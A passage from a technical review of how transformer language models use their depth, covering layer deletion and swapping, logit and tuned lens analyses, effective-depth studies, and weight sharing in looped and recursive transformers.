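The total update is the average of the layers' updates, so it is much smaller than their sum. Restoring the original total would take about M passes, and the best number of passes did grow roughly in proportion to M. Repetition is therefore not harmful in itself, and it works much better here, where the repeated block contains many functions and takes small steps.

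Layer order mattered most for mathematics. When the layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where it fell steeply. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × $42 as $142 instead of $126. Some layers evidently depend on the results of earlier layers, as they would in a multi-step calculation.

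The general pattern held in Mistral-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Sun and colleagues found that skipping the same fraction of layers had a similar effect in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Repeating a block in newer models

Several groups have kept every layer in place and run a block of them again, so the model loses none of its functions. The simplest version feeds the block's output back in unchanged as its next input. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried this with three passes on Gemma 2 2B, testing every possible choice of first and last layer for the block. Every version scored below the original model on WinoGrande, a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to.

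Averaging the looped states with the state from the normal pass improved results. Looping a block near the middle of the network worked best. In a control, replacing the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size gave worse results than looping. The gains from looping were small, mostly within the reported uncertainty, and Llama 3 8B improved on some benchmarks and declined on others.

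Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer an explanation for the failure at full strength. Layers after the block have learned to expect the state that one pass produces, and every extra pass moves the state further beyond it. Lippl and colleagues saw the same kind of overshooting in ResNets. Chen and colleagues therefore divide one step into K smaller ones. If g is a complete pass through the block, then

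h_(k+1) = (1 − 1/K) h_k + (1/K) g(h_k)

With K = 2, the model moves the state halfway towards g(h), then runs the block again from that point and takes another half-step. In a toy network, eight full passes raised the error from the original network's 0.015 to 335, while eight damped steps raised it to 1.04. Across seven families of language models, a variant of the method brought modest gains on most benchmarks. The largest was 2.64 percentage points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

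Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped and repeated every contiguous block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They found boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Skipping or repeating blocks that crossed layer 6 destroyed accuracy, while skipping blocks after layer 25 had little effect. The same boundaries appeared when they compared the token predictions from each layer's state.

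| Experiment | Model | What runs again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-7B | layer 16, in place of its neighbours | falls quickly to guessing |
| Lad and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | five layers at 80–90% of depth, each twice | higher benchmark scores |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | any block, three full passes | always below the 68.75% baseline on WinoGrande |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | layers 10–13, with averaging | 69.53% on WinoGrande |
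| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | layers 12–15, two half-steps | +0.55 points, average of 16 tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | all 28 layers, two half-steps | −27.73 points, average of 16 tasks |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | layers 18–22, one extra full pass | higher accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro |

The gain in Qwen3-8B came without damping, so full-strength repetition does not always fail. But a 36-layer model has 666 contiguous blocks, and the one that scores best probably looks somewhat better than it is. Training also affects the outcome. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating middle blocks consistently improved depth-grown models, which start training with few layers and add more as training proceeds.

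In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), Li and colleagues searched for a different arrangement of skipped and repeated layers for each question. They found many arrangements that were shorter than the normal pass or corrected its errors. Their earlier study, *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), almost never skipped the first layers, which agrees with the deletion tests.

Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced most of the search results on six models, but their analysis weakens those results as evidence for refinement. The search checks each arrangement of layers against the correct answer, which a model does not have in normal use. When a small network had to choose the arrangement from the question alone, its gains came only from fixing the format of the answers. With a prompt that already fixed the format, its first choice was always the normal pass. Undoing one skip or repeat in a successful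 arrangement also usually brought back the error. If repeated layers were interchangeable steps towards a better estimate, removing one should more often have left part of the benefit intact.

### What tolerance says about refinement

If each layer makes only a small update, a model can tolerate losing one even without iterative refinement, as Dherin and Munn's expansion shows. Small updates also explain why swapping neighbouring layers does less damage than deleting a layer.

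Other layers may also supply the same information as a deleted layer. Such a model could tolerate losing one layer but fail when several neighbouring layers are removed. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports this failure in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers removed, it kept 94% of its original GSM8K accuracy when none of the eight were neighbours, but only 40% when the selection method could choose consecutive layers. Spacing alone was not enough to preserve accuracy, since removing six to eight evenly spaced or random layers also lowered it considerably.

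Later layers could also correct the damage by changing their own outputs. Lad and colleagues cite research on this, but offer both self-repair and redundancy as hypotheses. Researchers can't distinguish the two from deletion scores alone. They would have to compare the later layers' outputs with and without the deleted layer, because only self-repair requires those layers to respond to the deletion.

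Lad and colleagues came closer to testing refinement by examining the outputs of swapped layers. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they compared each moved layer's output with its own normal output and with that of the layer it had replaced. During the feature engineering stage, when an MLP was moved one place earlier, its output was more like that of the layer it had replaced than like its own normal output. It was also closer to the replaced layer's output than neighbouring layers' outputs normally are to each other.

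Refinement would produce this pattern. Suppose layers l and l+1 both correct the same estimate. In the normal order, layer l+1 receives a state that layer l has already improved, so it writes a different correction. If layer l+1 is moved ahead of layer l, it receives the uncorrected state and writes roughly what layer l would have written. The pattern is evidence that layers in that part of the network estimate the same quantity, though it comes from only two models.

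The pattern changed about halfway through. MLP outputs became nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' outputs. When an MLP was swapped into another layer's place, its output was also nearly perpendicular to that layer's output, but stayed similar to its own normal output. These MLPs seem to have specialised, even though the model can still work with one of them deleted. Attention layers became more alike in GPT-2 XL and more distinct in Pythia.

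Stages and refinement are compatible if layers refine a shared estimate only within each stage, as Greff and colleagues proposed for ResNets. This fits Qwen3-8B better than refinement across the whole network, because if all its layers refined one estimate, we would not expect accuracy to collapse when a repeated block crosses layer 6. Layers within a stage can work on the same estimate without being interchangeable. For example, one layer may correct a word's meaning using its grammar and the next using a fact earlier in the text, in which case running the first layer twice would not replace the second.

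## How predictions form across unshared layers

Deleting or swapping layers shows how much a model depends on its layers and their order. Researchers track the prediction by decoding the residual stream after each layer. The decoded predictions usually approach the final answer gradually. This looks like refinement, but the later layers could be computing something new rather than improving an existing answer.

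### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

In 2020, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that a reasonable guess at the next token often appeared partway through the network and then converged on the final prediction. The method worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that, for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token in more than half of the layers.

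Part of the problem is what the lens leaves out. Write N for the final normalisation and W for the output matrix. Starting from the state h_l, the model's logits are

W N(h_l + f_l(h_l) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

The logit lens keeps h_l and sets all the remaining updates to zero. If the average of those updates is far from zero, the output matrix receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4–5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. The coordinates of the residual stream also drift with depth, so the output matrix can decode an early state incorrectly.

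The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects both problems with an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = W N(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l replaces the missing average, and the matrix A_l translates the state into the coordinates of the last layer. The researchers freeze the model and train each map to reproduce the model's final prediction, because a map trained on the true next token could learn things that the model has not. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, and its predictions generally improved from layer to layer. In Pythia-410M, erasing the directions that most influenced the lens's output also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18.

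Belrose and colleagues repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' gradient measurement on Pythia-6.9B. In every layer, the update had a negative cosine with the loss gradient at least 95% of the time, which is good evidence that updates tend to lower the loss. But the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient.

The tuned lens is weaker evidence that all layers estimate the same quantity, because every map has the same training target. A_l can also learn to anticipate what later layers usually do, so an early state can appear to contain results the model hasn't computed yet. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens for this reason in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, because they wanted to know how close a state was to a readable answer, not what it would become after more processing. Better evidence that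 layers estimate the same quantity is that a map trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers.

### What happens to the early guesses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models and found that most early guesses were common words. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these common-word guesses and nearly all first-layer guesses of rare tokens.

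Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". It partly fits the idea that successive layers estimate the same quantity, since a guess based on word frequency is a sensible starting point that can improve as attention gathers context. But later layers replace most of the first guesses, so they do more than sharpen them.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid answer letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the choice between them came later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this with activation patching. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced the state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The model therefore determines the type of answer before the specific answer.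 The experiment does not show whether the later layers reason about the options or just add up evidence for each.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer contributes to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly on mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each update relative to the stream dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Updates pointed partly against the stream through most of the first half, which tends to erase what it contains, and partly along it in the second half, which strengthens what is already there.

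Some decline in relative size is likely in any transformer of this type. The stream grows as layers add to it, and each layer reads a normalised copy, so a later layer needs larger weights to have the same relative effect. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages that. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped layers and measured how the later ones responded. If h̄_l is the state that reaches layer l after the skip, the relative change in that layer's update is

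‖f_l(h_l) − f_l(h̄_l)‖ / ‖f_l(h_l)‖

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates much more than skipping one in the second half. This comparison used the largest change across tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally. The layers in the second half were still about as important for the model's predictions, but all except a few at the very top had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. Most of their computation therefore goes into predicting the current token.

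Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the output distribution. Logit lens results support this, since the predictions begin to approach the final one at about the same depth. But these layers respond only weakly to one another, so in that respect they are closer to an ensemble than to a chain of corrections. The weak response is also evidence against self-repair as the main reason models tolerate the loss of a late layer.

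The researchers then asked whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers of the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large one. The researchers interpret the large model as a stretched version of the small one that takes smaller steps. This evidence comes from one pair of models and shows only which layers correspond best. The large model could still compute something new in the part of its states that the maps failed to predict.

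Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the sharp change at the midpoint that was common in the models studied. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40, mostly in a single layer.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps within one forward pass, a step that depends on an earlier result must run in a later layer. Harder problems should then use more depth. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state at a chosen layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, near the middle of the network, even those used in later steps.

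They also calculated a depth score. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens, the score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

d = the sum of l × e_l, divided by the sum of e_l

The score was no higher for harder competition mathematics problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops composing features and starts refining its prediction. Effective depth stayed a roughly constant fraction of total depth across model sizes. It was no greater for harder tasks or in models trained to write long chains of thought.

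Their three measures, however, put this point at different layers: 30, 40 and 45 of the 48 in Qwen 2.5 14B on grade-school mathematics. Results from a single logit-lens measure also varied by task. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave layer 20 on a language task, layer 1 on grade-school mathematics and layer 24 on contest mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

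A model could also reason in steps without a large change in average depth, for two reasons. First, a long answer contains many easy tokens, so the average can hide extra work on the hard ones. Second, the model could combine facts in pairs instead of one at a time. Eight facts would then become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven.

Curth and colleagues designed a more controlled test using short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must give Elizabeth's relationship to Michael. The stories required combining 2 to 10 relationships. Every answer was a single token, such as "daughter", so the model had to compute it in one forward pass. The researchers tested pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

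The logit lens showed family words from about two-thirds of the way through each network. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. The last layers often lowered the probability of family words. In the most extreme case, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on the 10-step stories reached 50% in its middle layers but was only 10% at the end, where its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this was partly because the model expected a different prompt format, but whatever the cause, its last layers did more than refine the answer.

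The researchers used activation patching to find the layers at which information moved between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the state from the original story at one layer and position. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, later positions either have not yet received the information or can still retrieve it from that word. If restoring the state at the final position brings back the answer, the information has already reached that position. Pretrained models generally began moving information at earlier layers when the stories were longer. In some tests the information also reached the final position at an earlier layer, but not when the stories contained more varied relationships.

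Curth and colleagues then finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full finetuning changed every weight, while LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights, changed only the attention parts.

| | Pretrained | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harder stories become readable later | in some larger models | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers that move information between tokens | somewhat more for longer stories | more for longer stories | many more overall, and more for longer stories |
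| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on ordinary text | 15.6 | 15.7 | above 1,000 |

Full finetuning gave the clearest evidence that a transformer can use more layers for harder problems, but it destroyed the models' general language ability. The fully finetuned models, unlike the LoRA models, also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relationships, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models had no spare layers for longer chains. A pretrained model may use its depth less flexibly because it needs some layers for other work, such as combining token fragments.

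How a model uses its depth also depends on its training data and objective. When Csordás and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its use of depth barely changed. Small models trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for later steps, although the researchers inspected only four examples. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that shares weights between layers. On longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT scored higher than a standard transformer (63% to 48%) when both learned to predict only the answers, but lower (36% to 41%) when they also learned to predict the questions. Csordás and colleagues argue that if pretraining keeps a model's use of depth fixed, looping its layers will not solve the problem.

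### Refining an answer and taking reasoning steps

Layers that refine an output distribution successively improve a prediction of the final answer, whereas layers that reason in steps compute different quantities, each of which depends on an earlier one. To calculate (2 + 3) × 4, a refining network might estimate 17, then 19, then 20, while a network that reasons in steps would first compute 5 and then use it to get 20. A model can also do both, for example by working out an answer in steps and then refining the probability it assigns to that answer.

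A smooth logit-lens curve cannot show which of these is happening, partly because researchers usually average over many examples. Suppose the probability of the right answer jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 11 for the first of ten questions, at layer 12 for the second, and so on up to layer 20 for the tenth. The average rises smoothly by 0.1 per layer, even though no individual answer formed gradually.

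Even on one question, a gradual rise in the right answer's probability could come from a chain of deductions. Curth and colleagues' stories had 14 possible answers. Learning that the person is a woman leaves seven, and learning that she belongs to a younger generation leaves three: daughter, granddaughter and niece. If the model treats the remaining options as equally likely, the right answer's probability rises from 1/14 to 1/7, then 1/3, and finally 1. The curve would look the same whether each deduction depended on the previous one or the layers found three separate clues. A sudden jump is ambiguous too, because a model could refine an estimate in a format the lens can't decode and translate it only at the end.

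Looking for the intermediate result, which is 5 in the arithmetic example, is more informative. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does this for models that reason in vectors instead of written text. It measures the probabilities that the logit lens gives to the correct intermediate value and the final answer at each position. A model may still reason in steps even if the intermediate value isn't found, because, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, it may rely on information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens.

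*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens is correlational, so it does not test what role a decoded token plays. Activation patching can test this by replacing the state that represents 5 with one that represents 6. If the model multiplies the stored value by 4, its answer should change from 20 to 24. If the answer stays at 20, the model may have reached it another way or may have another copy of the 5. Logit-lens results from looped models such as Huginn need the same kind of check.

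## Whether refinement implies that layers can share weights

Results from standard transformers suggest an argument for looping. Neighbouring layers can be swapped with little damage, so they must do the same job, and one block run several times could replace them. Jastrzębski and colleagues reasoned this way about ResNets, writing that the top blocks "should be shareable, because they perform similar iterative refinement". Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had already conjectured that deep networks work well because they approximate recurrent computation, in which a shallow network applies the same weights repeatedly.

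A network can tolerate having two layers swapped even if those layers are not similar. Even layers that refine the same estimate may need different weights, so refinement does not imply that layers can share them.

### Swapping two layers that have nothing in common

Dherin and Munn's expansion shows that swapping two neighbouring layers with small updates has only a second-order effect. If the layers add f_1 and f_2 to a state h, the results of the two orders differ, to second order, by

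f_2′(h) f_1(h) − f_1′(h) f_2(h)

This difference is small whatever the two layers compute.

A small example shows how different the layers can be. Let the state be x = (1, 1), and let f_1(x) = 0.1Ax and f_2(x) = 0.1Bx, with

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

Layer 1 adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first, and layer 2 adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second. The layers use different inputs, and their updates are perpendicular. Starting from (1, 1), the normal order moves the state to (1.10, 1.00) and then to (1.10, 1.11). The reverse order ends at (1.11, 1.10), almost the same place. The table compares this swap with other changes to the two layers.

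| What runs | Final state | Distance from the normal result |
|---|---|---|
| f_1, then f_2 (normal) | (1.10, 1.11) | 0 |
| f_2, then f_1 | (1.11, 1.10) | 0.014 |
| f_1 only | (1.10, 1.00) | 0.110 |
| f_1 twice | (1.20, 1.00) | 0.149 |
| the average of f_1 and f_2, twice | (1.1025, 1.1025) | 0.008 |

Of the first three changes, swapping the layers does the least damage, deletion does more, and copying one layer over the other does the most. Sun and colleagues found the same ranking when they altered the middle layers of Llama2-7B. The toy layers produce this ranking even though they have nothing in common. If two layers computed the same function, copying one over the other would do no harm, so the damage from copying is evidence that the layers differ.

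### What one shared block would have to contain

The last row of the table replaces both layers with their average, g(x) = (f_1(x) + f_2(x))/2, and runs it twice. The state goes to (1.05, 1.05) and then to (1.1025, 1.1025), which is closer to the normal result than the swapped order is. This works for any number of layers with small updates. If g is the average of n updates, adding g to the state n times gives

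h + f_1(h) + f_2(h) + … + f_n(h) + higher-order terms

If one block can compute the average of several different layers, repeating it matches the original stack to first order, so it can replace those layers even though they differ.

In the example this costs nothing, because A + B is a matrix of the same size as A. For MLPs it can be expensive. Write a layer's MLP as V_i σ(U_i h), where U_i reads from the state, σ is the nonlinearity and V_i writes the result back. The average of two such layers is

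½ V_1 σ(U_1 h) + ½ V_2 σ(U_2 h)

A shared block that runs twice in place of two layers could output the average of what their MLPs output. Such a block is an MLP with the neurons of both layers, so in general it is twice as wide as either layer's MLP. It stores as many weights as the two separate MLPs did, and running it twice takes twice as much arithmetic as running each of them once. Averaging the weights instead of the outputs keeps the block small but can destroy what it computes. For example, if one neuron outputs max(0, x) and another outputs max(0, −x), the average of their outputs is |x|/2. But their input weights, 1 and −1, average to 0, so a neuron with the averaged weight always outputs 0. Weight sharing saves memory only to the extent that the layers use the same neurons or can work without some of them.

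Averaging also discards the order of the layers. In the original stack, layer 2 uses layer 1's output, but layer 1 doesn't use layer 2's. In the shared block, each uses the other's output equally in the next pass. This does little harm if the layers contribute independent evidence, but it matters if layer 2 has to multiply a sum that layer 1 computes.

A shared block can recover the order if the state tells it which loop it is in. Let one coordinate, c, start at 0 and increase by 1 in each loop. Let M be a large number and σ(x) = max(0, x), and let the block's update be

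V_1 σ(U_1 h − Mc) + V_2 σ(U_2 h − M(1 − c))

with Mc and M(1 − c) subtracted from every neuron's input. In the first loop, c = 0 and the large negative input silences layer 2's neurons. In the second, c = 1 and layer 1's neurons are silent. Two loops then reproduce the two original MLPs exactly, however unrelated they are. A looped model can therefore carry out a sequence of different operations, so the fact that it works well does not show that its loops refine anything.

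Refinement does not guarantee that sharing will work, either, because that depends on how the layers refine. If every layer takes a small step along a path defined by the same function of the state, the layers' weights are already interchangeable. Averaging is less favourable to sharing, because repeating a shared block does not average out an error that the block makes in every loop. Liu and colleagues' results for language models fit averaging better than they fit a smooth path.

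The evidence also doesn't match the design, because the swapping experiments compare neighbouring layers, while a loop of k layers ties the weights of layers k places apart. In *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*, Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024) converted the 18-layer Gemma 2B into nine layers that run twice, so layer 1 shared its weights with layer 10. If it is neighbouring layers that do the same job, it would make more sense to run each layer twice before moving to the next.

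### Predictions for looped models

If the loops of a trained model do refine an estimate, four things should follow:

- The state should converge, with each loop changing it less than the one before.
- Running more loops than in training should do no harm.
- One readout, such as the output matrix or a probe trained after a single loop, should work after every loop.
- The stages of inference should either spread over the loops, so that early loops combine token fragments and late ones sharpen the prediction, or repeat in full within each loop.

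Sharing weights guarantees none of these. The averaged block in the example matches the two original layers closely after two loops, but it multiplies the state (1, 1) by 1.05 every time it runs, so after 100 loops the state has grown more than 130-fold. Input injection does not solve this by itself. Liao and Poggio analyse a residual network that receives its input x again at every step. In the linear case the update is

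h_(t+1) = h_t + K h_t + x

and the state stops changing only when K h = −x. The block has to learn an update that exactly cancels the injected input. In their experiments with networks that had a single state, adding the input again at every step lowered performance, because raw input ended up in the final representation.

The second prediction follows from convergence only if the state settles near the right answer within the number of loops used in training. A model can pass this test without converging if its state keeps moving in directions that the output matrix maps to zero.

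The third prediction comes from same-quantity estimation. If each loop improves an estimate of the same features, the format should stay the same across loops. Weight sharing is another reason to expect this, since the block has to process its own output, but a block can use a counter to treat its input differently in each loop. A model can also easily be trained to have a readout that works at every loop. Bae and colleagues continued training their looped Gemma with an extra loss, weighted at 0.1, on its predictions after the first of its two loops. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was then 48.0% after the first loop and 52.6% after the second. Such a readout is therefore stronger evidence in models such as Huginn, whose training loss is computed only from the final state.

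The two forms of the fourth prediction describe different kinds of model. If the stages are spread across the loops, each layer has to perform different functions in different loops, and the model resembles an ordinary deep stack with fewer weights. If the stages repeat in each loop, each layer keeps the same function and each loop revises the previous loop's output, which fits refinement better. Letting the weights differ slightly between loops should help more in the first case.

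### Shared blocks in image networks

Liao and Poggio pointed out that a ResNet whose blocks all have the same weights is exactly a recurrent network, with depth in place of time. They tested weight sharing on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of ResNet, one that kept the same dimensions throughout and ran for ten steps, and one that had three stages. They report that a ResNet with shared weights "retains most of its performance", though they don't give a figure for the drop in the text. A larger recurrent design, with two states that feed into each other, did better with shared weights than either ResNet did with separate ones.

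Even here the steps were not quite identical. Performance generally suffered when all steps shared the same batch normalisation means and variances, and recovered when each step had its own.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found that plain weight sharing worked badly in deeper networks. They took a 110-layer ResNet with 18 blocks in each of its three stages and tied all the blocks from the fifth onwards within each stage. This cut the number of weights to about a third, but the activations and gradients exploded at the start of training. Jastrzębski and colleagues noted that Liao and Poggio had compared shallow ResNets with shared networks that had more blocks.

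Repeating the same block makes such growth likely. Suppose each block's update is a tenth as long as the state. With separate random weights in many dimensions, each update would be roughly perpendicular to the state, so 20 blocks would lengthen the state by only about 10%. If a repeated block keeps adding updates along the direction it amplifies, the state grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, or 6.7 after 20 repetitions.

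The network with plain sharing also overfitted. Its training accuracy was similar to that of an unshared 38-layer ResNet with about as many weights, but its validation accuracy was lower. The researchers then gave each use of a shared block its own normalisation, including the learned scale and shift, and set the initial scale to 0.1. Separating the batch statistics mattered most. The extra normalisation for 36 further layers adds only about 3,000 weights to a network of 570,000.

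| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, unshared | 1.73 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |
| 110 layers, shared, separate normalisation | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 38 layers, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared network did worse than the 38-layer network without separate normalisation and better with it, coming within about half a percentage point of the unshared 110-layer network. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the gap to the 110-layer network was 2.4 points, and the shared network did slightly worse than the 38-layer one. The extra executed depth therefore improved accuracy little on the harder task, even though the shared blocks' updates still pointed in a direction that lowers the loss, with negative cosines to the loss gradient much like those in the unshared network.

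### Converting trained language models

The argument from swapping concerns layers that have already learned their functions, so the closest test is to tie the layers of a trained model. Bae and colleagues did this with Gemma 2B, TinyLlama and Pythia 1B. They chose starting weights for half as many layers, ran the block twice with no prelude or coda, and trained the result on 15 billion more tokens. Taking layers at regular intervals, including the first and last, gave the best starting weights. Averaging the weights of the layers to be tied was much worse for Gemma, with a perplexity of 15.15 after training compared with 12.85. Bae and colleagues suspected that averaged normalisation weights made the model unstable, but setting those weights in other ways did not consistently help. Corresponding neurons may also sit at different positions in different layers, in which case averaging would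 mix unrelated ones.

Strict tying lowered Gemma's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 60.1% to 51.7%, compared with an unshared model given the same additional training. The loss was 5.3 points for Pythia and 3.7 for TinyLlama. The loss was larger for models that had been trained on more text before conversion, which was about 3 trillion tokens for Gemma, 300 billion for Pythia and 105 billion for the early TinyLlama checkpoint. Tying may reduce accuracy more in well-trained models, but three models that also differ in other ways aren't enough to establish this.

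Much of the looped models' performance came from the weights they inherited. A looped Gemma that started from random weights reached only 37.6%, no better than the 38.2% of a nine-layer model of the same size without looping. In the smaller Pythia-410M, inheriting half the layers without looping lowered perplexity from 14.11 to 11.48, and looping those layers lowered it further to 11.03.

The researchers then relaxed the tying with low-rank adapters (LoRA). If W is a shared weight matrix, loop t uses

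W + B_t A_t

where B_t has r columns and A_t has r rows. The rank r limits how far the loops can differ. At r = 0 the loops are identical, and with a large enough r each layer could recover its original weights. To start the adapters, the researchers used the best rank-r approximation to the difference between each original layer and the shared one. All the weights, shared and separate, then trained together.

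The next table gives Gemma's perplexity after 15 billion tokens. The share of the gap recovered uses the best strictly tied model as its baseline, and the share of weights restored is the number of adapter weights divided by the number of weights that tying removed.

| Version of Gemma | Weights (billions) | Perplexity | Weights restored | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly tied | 0.99 | 12.85 | 0% | 0% |
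| Adapters, rank 64 | 1.07 | 12.83 | 8% | 1% |
| Adapters, rank 128 | 1.15 | 12.52 | 16% | 16% |
| Adapters, rank 256 | 1.30 | 12.10 | 31% | 36% |
| Adapters, rank 512 | 1.60 | 11.83 | 61% | 49% |
| Unshared | 1.99 | 10.76 | 100% | 100% |

The adapters recovered quality roughly in proportion to the number of weights they restored. If the tied layers had been nearly the same, a small correction should have closed most of the gap. Small adapters look more effective when measured from the block with averaged weights, where these relaxed models started. Rank-64 adapters recover about half the gap from that block's perplexity of 15.15, but most of that gain repairs damage that a better choice of starting weights avoids. Adding adapters to the block made from regularly spaced layers often made it worse, which Bae and colleagues attribute to the layers being too different for a low-rank correction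 to capture.

After training on 60 billion tokens with the original model as a teacher, the rank-512 version scored 58.4% on the benchmarks, compared with 58.6% for the unshared model. But the rank-512 version still stores four-fifths as many weights. The unshared model's score had also fallen from 61.7% because the new training text suited it less well.

McLeish and colleagues had more success with identical loops. Their looped TinyLlama kept about 73% of the original model's non-embedding weights. When they trained it directly on a mixture of web text, general instructions and mathematics, it scored 52.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 61.2% for the unlooped model. They then tried training both models on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, which they called a "healing" phase, before the mixture. This time the looped model scored 65.2% on ARC-Easy and the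 unlooped model 62.5%. On GSM8K, the looped model scored 51.2% and the unlooped model 45.2%.

Training therefore repaired most of the damage from removing and tying layers, at least on these benchmarks. But the looped model ran its block 32 times in these tests, so it executed 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers, while TinyLlama executes 22. With a single loop, it scored 52.7% on ARC-Easy and 26.5% on GSM8K. The experiment shows that a shared block can benefit from much more computation, but it doesn't show that the block matches separate layers at equal depth. The unshared prelude and coda may also have helped. McLeish and colleagues didn't try per-loop adapters, so we don't know whether these would have improved the result further.

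### Training with small differences between loops

Conversion starts from layers that have already specialised. A model trained with shared weights from the beginning could instead learn functions that suit every loop. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained such models at Meta with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 32 loops. They measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text.

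Moderate looping improved on an unlooped model with the same stored layers. The gains shrank as the number of loops in training grew. In the smallest models, the only ones trained with up to 32 loops, the gains eventually reversed or training became unstable.

The study also tested which layers to tie. One design ran the whole stack repeatedly (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3), and another repeated each layer before moving on (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Both store and execute the same number of layers. If looping worked because neighbouring layers do the same job, repeating each layer should have worked better. Repeating each layer was competitive in models with 100 and 200 million parameters, but only with two loops. In larger models, looping the whole stack generally did better, and at 1 billion parameters it had the lowest loss for any given number of loops.

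A likely reason is that a second pass through the whole stack lets early layers use the results of late ones, while immediate repetition does not. If so, looping helps at least partly by creating longer chains of different operations. Refinement is still possible because the second pass could revise the same estimate.

Looping only the middle third of the layers gave more improvement for a small amount of extra training computation. That fits the idea that the first and last layers have special roles and benefit less from repetition.

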